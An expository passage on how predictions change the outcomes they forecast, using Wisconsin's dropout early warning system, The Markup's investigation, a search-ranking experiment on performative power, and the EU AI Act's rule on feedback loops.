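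*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes two such trials of early warning systems that predict which pupils will drop out. The larger one involved 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a system, but suspensions and low grades were no different. Many schools had struggled to put the system into practice. The other, a two-year trial in 41 schools, had similar results.

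Cluster trials need many schools because pupils at the same school tend to have similar results. If 5 percent of the variation in graduation lies between schools, 38,000 pupils in 73 schools provide about as much information as 1,400 pupils chosen independently. If a system flags 11 percent of pupils and raises their graduation rate by 5 points, the overall rate rises by about half a point. The standard error of the comparison would be about 1.6 points, so the trial would almost certainly fail to detect the effect.

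Researchers could improve their odds of detecting an effect by also running the model in the schools without a system, hiding its scores there, and comparing only the pupils it flags. They would then be looking for an effect of 5 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so the result would often still be inconclusive.

### How Wisconsin's warnings reached schools

Wisconsin introduced its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year the state trained new models on the five most recent groups of pupils with known graduation results. The models used more than 40 facts about each pupil and their school, including test scores, absences, suspensions, race and family income.

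The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes the score and risk label that schools received for every pupil in grades 6 to 9. The score, from 0 to 100, was the pupil's estimated chance of graduating from high school on time, and the label was low, moderate or high. The label was "high" if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. The margin was nearly always about 3 points, so in practice pupils who scored below about 75.5 were labeled high risk.

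Staff could log on to see the scores, and counselors used them mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The state recommended, but didn't require, starting with the high-risk pupils, about 11 percent of the total. Schools chose what help to give, such as tutoring or counseling.

The system ranked pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 percent of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70 percent of high-risk pupils. But the scores were much lower than pupils' actual graduation rates. White pupils with scores of around 35 and non-White pupils with scores of around 60 both graduated at a rate of 80 percent. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White pupils before non-White pupils with the same risk.

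As with the sepsis warnings, the scores might have looked too pessimistic because schools had helped the high-risk pupils. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues needed to know what effect the labels had.

### Either side of the line

A pupil with a score of 75.4 and one with a score of 75.6 are almost equally likely to graduate, but in Wisconsin the first got a high-risk label and the second a moderate-risk one. A regression discontinuity design compares pupils like these, just below and just above a threshold, in place of a randomized trial. Researchers fit a line to the graduation rates on each side and measure the gap between the two lines at the threshold. This gap is the effect of the label if nothing else changes abruptly there.

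Perdomo and colleagues studied pupils within one point of the threshold, in districts that logged on at least once a year. Pupils on the two sides had similar attendance, race and family income. Scores didn't bunch on either side, as they might have if someone had adjusted them to change a pupil's label.

| Comparison | Pupils | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
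| High instead of moderate, within 1 point | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| High instead of moderate, within half a point | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to +15.5 |
| High instead of moderate, within 2 points | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to +7.3 |
| Moderate instead of low, within 1 point | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

The main estimate is that a high-risk label raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it held for every high-risk pupil, about 340 more pupils would graduate each year, with a confidence interval from about 140 fewer to 830 more.

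The study was too small to settle the question. It had an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically clear result only if the true effect was at least about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point effect as reliably would have taken nearly four times as many pupils near the line. The best estimate is also less stable than the overall conclusion, because it halves when the comparison includes pupils within two points of the line. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin as a place where pupils' chances jump at a cutoff, but this evidence doesn't show whether they do.

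Even a precise estimate would apply only to pupils near the line. The label's effect could be different for a pupil with a score of 30, who might get far more help or be much harder to help. Schools could also set their own threshold. A school that used 70 would have treated pupils at 75.4 and 75.6 alike, which pulls the estimate toward zero. A counselor who read the scores and ignored the labels would have the same effect. If counselors had little time, the estimate could instead exaggerate the label's effect, because helping high-risk pupils may have taken time away from moderate-risk pupils just across the line.

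Perdomo and colleagues therefore tried a second test. If the warnings changed who graduated, then adding them to a prediction that already uses all the facts about the pupil should make it more accurate. Adding them barely changed the AUC, which was 0.863 with the warnings and 0.862 without them. But those same facts almost entirely determined the warnings. Pupils with the same facts could get different warnings only because the model changed slightly from one year to the next, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

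Among White pupils who graduated at a rate of 80 percent, scores were about 45 points too low, but the label's effect at the cutoff was probably no more than 12 points. Unless help worked far better for pupils with low scores than for those near the cutoff, most of the gap was ordinary prediction error rather than an effect of the label.

### Is an individual score necessary?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed a score for each pupil. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. They then compared the 11 percent of pupils each model rated at highest risk. In the full model's group, 61 percent graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the other group.

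They argue that this difference doesn't matter for deciding whom to help. A program that adds 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating would produce the same number of extra graduates in either group, because both have room for that increase. School-level information is also cheaper, and it can be used to fund things that can't be given to individual pupils, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

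The argument assumes that help raises the graduation rate by the same number of percentage points in both groups. If help instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise drop out to graduate, it would produce about 4.9 extra graduates per hundred pupils chosen by the full model and 4 per hundred chosen by school. Using individual scores would then produce about a fifth more extra graduates. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils at successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against applying their result to places with a different pattern of segregation, such as New York City.

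They conclude that Wisconsin lacked effective help for at-risk pupils more than it lacked ways to find them. A trial that Liu and colleagues cite is consistent with this. An advising program at Georgia State University that used student data raised graduation by 7 percentage points over six years, and its students received advice as well as predictions.

### The investigation and the pause

The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* is more critical, reporting that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil wouldn't graduate on time. That figure counts every pupil labeled high-risk who graduated on time as an error. But DEWS also gave that label to pupils with a 75 percent chance of graduating on time, so many pupils with the label would have done so even if every score had been accurate.

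The Markup also found that the system was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White ones. This finding and the finding that scores were most pessimistic for White pupils can both be true, because a group with lower graduation rates has more pupils scoring below the cutoff, including more who go on to graduate.

The investigation's account of how schools used the labels is harder to rebut. One superintendent told The Markup, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Middle schools in Racine had used the scores to choose pupils for a program that sent disruptive children to a separate classroom. Students called the high-risk label stigmatizing and discouraging. The state's guide for schools didn't mention that race was one of the inputs. A state spokesperson replied that the analysis wasn't racist and was "math that reflects our systems".

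The Markup, citing Perdomo and colleagues' then-unpublished findings, reported that DEWS had no effect on the graduation rates of high-risk pupils. The published paper says only that they couldn't rule out zero effect. In *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, García Mathewson wrote more cautiously that the label may not have helped. She added that this uncertainty matters legally because American governments may treat people differently by race only if doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Preventing dropouts is such a purpose, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told her that a stigmatizing label with no demonstrable benefit could violate pupils' civil rights.

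In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system for college readiness, and it removed the scores from the dashboard on October 12. The state had used DEWS for a decade without establishing whether the warnings helped. The department's letter said it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. The letter didn't mention the study or the investigation.

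### Performative power

A trial or a threshold comparison measures what one use of a model did. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a broader quantity, the most that an organization could change people's behavior by changing its model. Let z(u) be what person u does now and z_f(u) what the same person would do if the organization switched to model f. Then

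performative power = the largest value, over all available f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Suppose Norwell's only alternative is to stop using its scores. Of every 100 employees, using the scores leads to offers that keep 20 who would have left, and to clumsy managers driving away 5 who would have stayed. Resignations are 15 points lower, but Norwell has changed what 25 of the 100 do, so its performative power is 25 points. A randomized trial would show only the 15-point drop, because nobody can observe the same employee both with and without the scores. The trial's result is therefore a lower bound on performative power. The true figure may be higher still if Norwell has options that the trial didn't test.

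Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power, or ability to change people's behavior, can't predict much better by steering people than by fitting existing data. In their market model, competition limits this power, and two firms that offer identical services may have none because users can switch. Competition is less likely to limit it in a school or court, because a pupil or defendant usually has no other forecaster to switch to.

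*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured a lower bound for online search. The European Commission had fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the parties disputed how much a result's position affects clicks. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results for each search. More than 80 people made about 57,000 searches with it over five months.

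When the extension swapped Google's first and second results, clicks on the result that had been first fell by 42 percent. Swapping the first and third cut them by more than 50 percent. In searches where the extension combined a lower position with ads or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66 percent. People's clicks therefore depended partly on how the results were arranged, not only on fixed preferences.

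These percentages are relative to the usual number of clicks, whereas performative power is measured in clicks per search. If the first result normally gets 40 clicks per hundred searches, a 42 percent fall is a loss of about 17 clicks per hundred searches, so Google's power over that result is at least 17 percentage points.

The experiment changed what only a few dozen of the search engine's users saw. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, the result extends to all users only if one person's clicks don't influence another's. The experiment also can't show how websites would respond to a permanent change. Performative power measures influence, whether or not it is harmful. Still, an employer could copy the method cheaply. Norwell could shuffle the list of names it sends to managers and see whether the people at the top get most of the offers.

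### Predicting the result of each action

Once an organization knows that its forecasts affect behavior, it can account for that effect in the forecasts. Norwell's 30 percent is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the employee will get an offer. Prediction under intervention replaces it with a separate forecast for each action, such as 30 percent without an offer and 15 percent with one. Both can be right whatever the manager decides. They can also stay calibrated even when they change decisions, which van Amsterdam and colleagues proved impossible for a single score.

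Separate forecasts with and without an offer also show who would benefit from one. Suppose one employee's risk of leaving is 60 percent without an offer and 58 percent with one, while another's is 30 percent without and 15 percent with. A manager who could make only one offer and had a list ranked by risk would choose the first employee, though the offer would lower the second employee's risk by 15 points and the first's by only 2.

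These forecasts require records of what happened to similar people under each action. The radiotherapy center in the earlier example had treated everyone, so it had no records of how patients with fast-growing tumors would do without treatment. If Norwell made offers to everyone above its threshold, it would no longer see what such employees do without an offer.

Even when the records contain both actions, managers may have chosen between them for reasons nobody wrote down. If they make offers mainly to people who have complained about their jobs, the offers will seem to cause resignations. Liu and colleagues point out that analysts can't tell from the records whether such reasons exist. They can only calculate how strong the reasons would have to be to change the conclusion.

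Better forecasts also have no effect if nobody uses them. Liu and colleagues cite a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the employment program likely to help each jobseeker most. If managers become colder toward people with high scores, then showing managers a score is an action that matters, just as an offer is, and Norwell would need a forecast for it too.

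### Withholding help in order to measure it

A comparison group whose scores stay hidden solves most of these problems. It shows what happens without the scores, and it stays up to date. It also works when outside conditions change, unlike Hardt's method of estimating feedback from two retrainings.

The obvious objection to hiding scores is that some people in the comparison group will miss help they needed. If Norwell's offers work, hiding the scores of 50 high scorers means losing seven or eight employees it could have kept. In a hospital, patients could die. The people in the comparison group take on these risks for the benefit of others, often without having agreed to.

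The objection holds only if the scores help, which the organization usually doesn't know. If Wisconsin had hidden a random share of its labels from the start, it might have learned years earlier whether they raised graduation rates. If the labels did more harm through stigma than good through tutoring, the pupils without them would have been better off. Wisconsin was also experimenting on pupils when it gave every school the scores at once, but it had no comparison group.

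An organization can also hide a score and still help the person it describes. Dane County's judges still decided every case, and a counselor can still help a pupil who has no label. When there isn't enough help for everyone, an organization can help those with the clearest need and draw lots among people at the margin, which Liu and colleagues call a tie-breaking design. Researchers have used it to evaluate a program that required unemployed people to use job services if they seemed likely to stay out of work for a long time.

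This reply fails where good evidence already shows that acting on the forecast helps and there is enough help for everyone. If a hospital knows that early treatment for sepsis saves lives, and that its doctors give it only after a warning, it has no good reason to hide warnings. It could instead introduce the model one ward at a time, in random order, until every ward has it. Liu and colleagues also recommend setting rules in advance for stopping a trial early. A comparison group too small to produce a useful result is hard to defend in any setting, because its members go without help and nobody learns anything.

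### Recording and limiting who sees a score

The Wisconsin case also shows what an organization should record. The state could tell which districts had logged on to the dashboard, but only from 2018, and one visit was enough to download every score. It didn't know which counselors had looked at which pupils' scores, so if the label had no effect, nobody could tell whether counselors had ignored it or had acted on it with help that didn't work. The state also replaced each year's preliminary scores with final ones without keeping the originals, though few labels changed.

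A useful log would contain the score as staff first saw it, the model's version, who opened the score and when, and what they did next. When the organization trains its next model, it can use the log to exclude, or at least mark, the cases that the earlier model influenced. Wisconsin needed to do this because three of the five groups of pupils used to train its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 had already received scores.

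Usage logs alone don't measure a prediction's effect, because people who consult a model differ from those who don't. Wisconsin school districts that logged on to the prediction system more often tended to have lower graduation rates, probably because districts with more at-risk pupils had more reason to use it, rather than because the predictions did harm.

An organization can also reduce unintended effects by limiting who sees a score. If only one trained member of Norwell's HR staff sees the scores and arranges the offers, managers won't see a score that could make them colder toward an employee. Limiting what a score is used for also matters. Liu and colleagues note that predictions spread beyond their original purpose, as when employers use credit scores in hiring. Racine's schools similarly used a graduation forecast to choose pupils for a discipline program.

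But secrecy has a drawback for the people being scored. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe their shock at learning, late in their junior year of high school, that the state had been predicting who would drop out. People can't challenge a mistaken score if they don't know it exists. Yet in Bauer and Gill's experiment, people who learned of a mistaken score tended to behave as it predicted. One compromise is to tell people that a model exists, what information it uses and what decisions it affects, and to give them their own score on request. Using school-level information avoids much of the problem, since there is then no personal score to hide or disclose.

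### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such loops with suitable measures. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system biased against one group. If the developer retrains it on its own decisions, the bias can grow.

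High-risk systems include many of those used in employment and education. But the rule doesn't cover a model that stops learning once it is deployed, even if doctors' responses to its predictions make them come true. It is also unclear whether a model that Norwell retrains each January "continues to learn" or is replaced by a new one. And because the rule concerns biased outputs, it might not cover a forecast that is accurate only because people acted on it. Article 15 separately requires all high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from their interaction with people, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether a forecast changed the outcome.

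The rule doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, it was due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment and education. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer in the EU that deploys a resignation model before December 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the rule, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.
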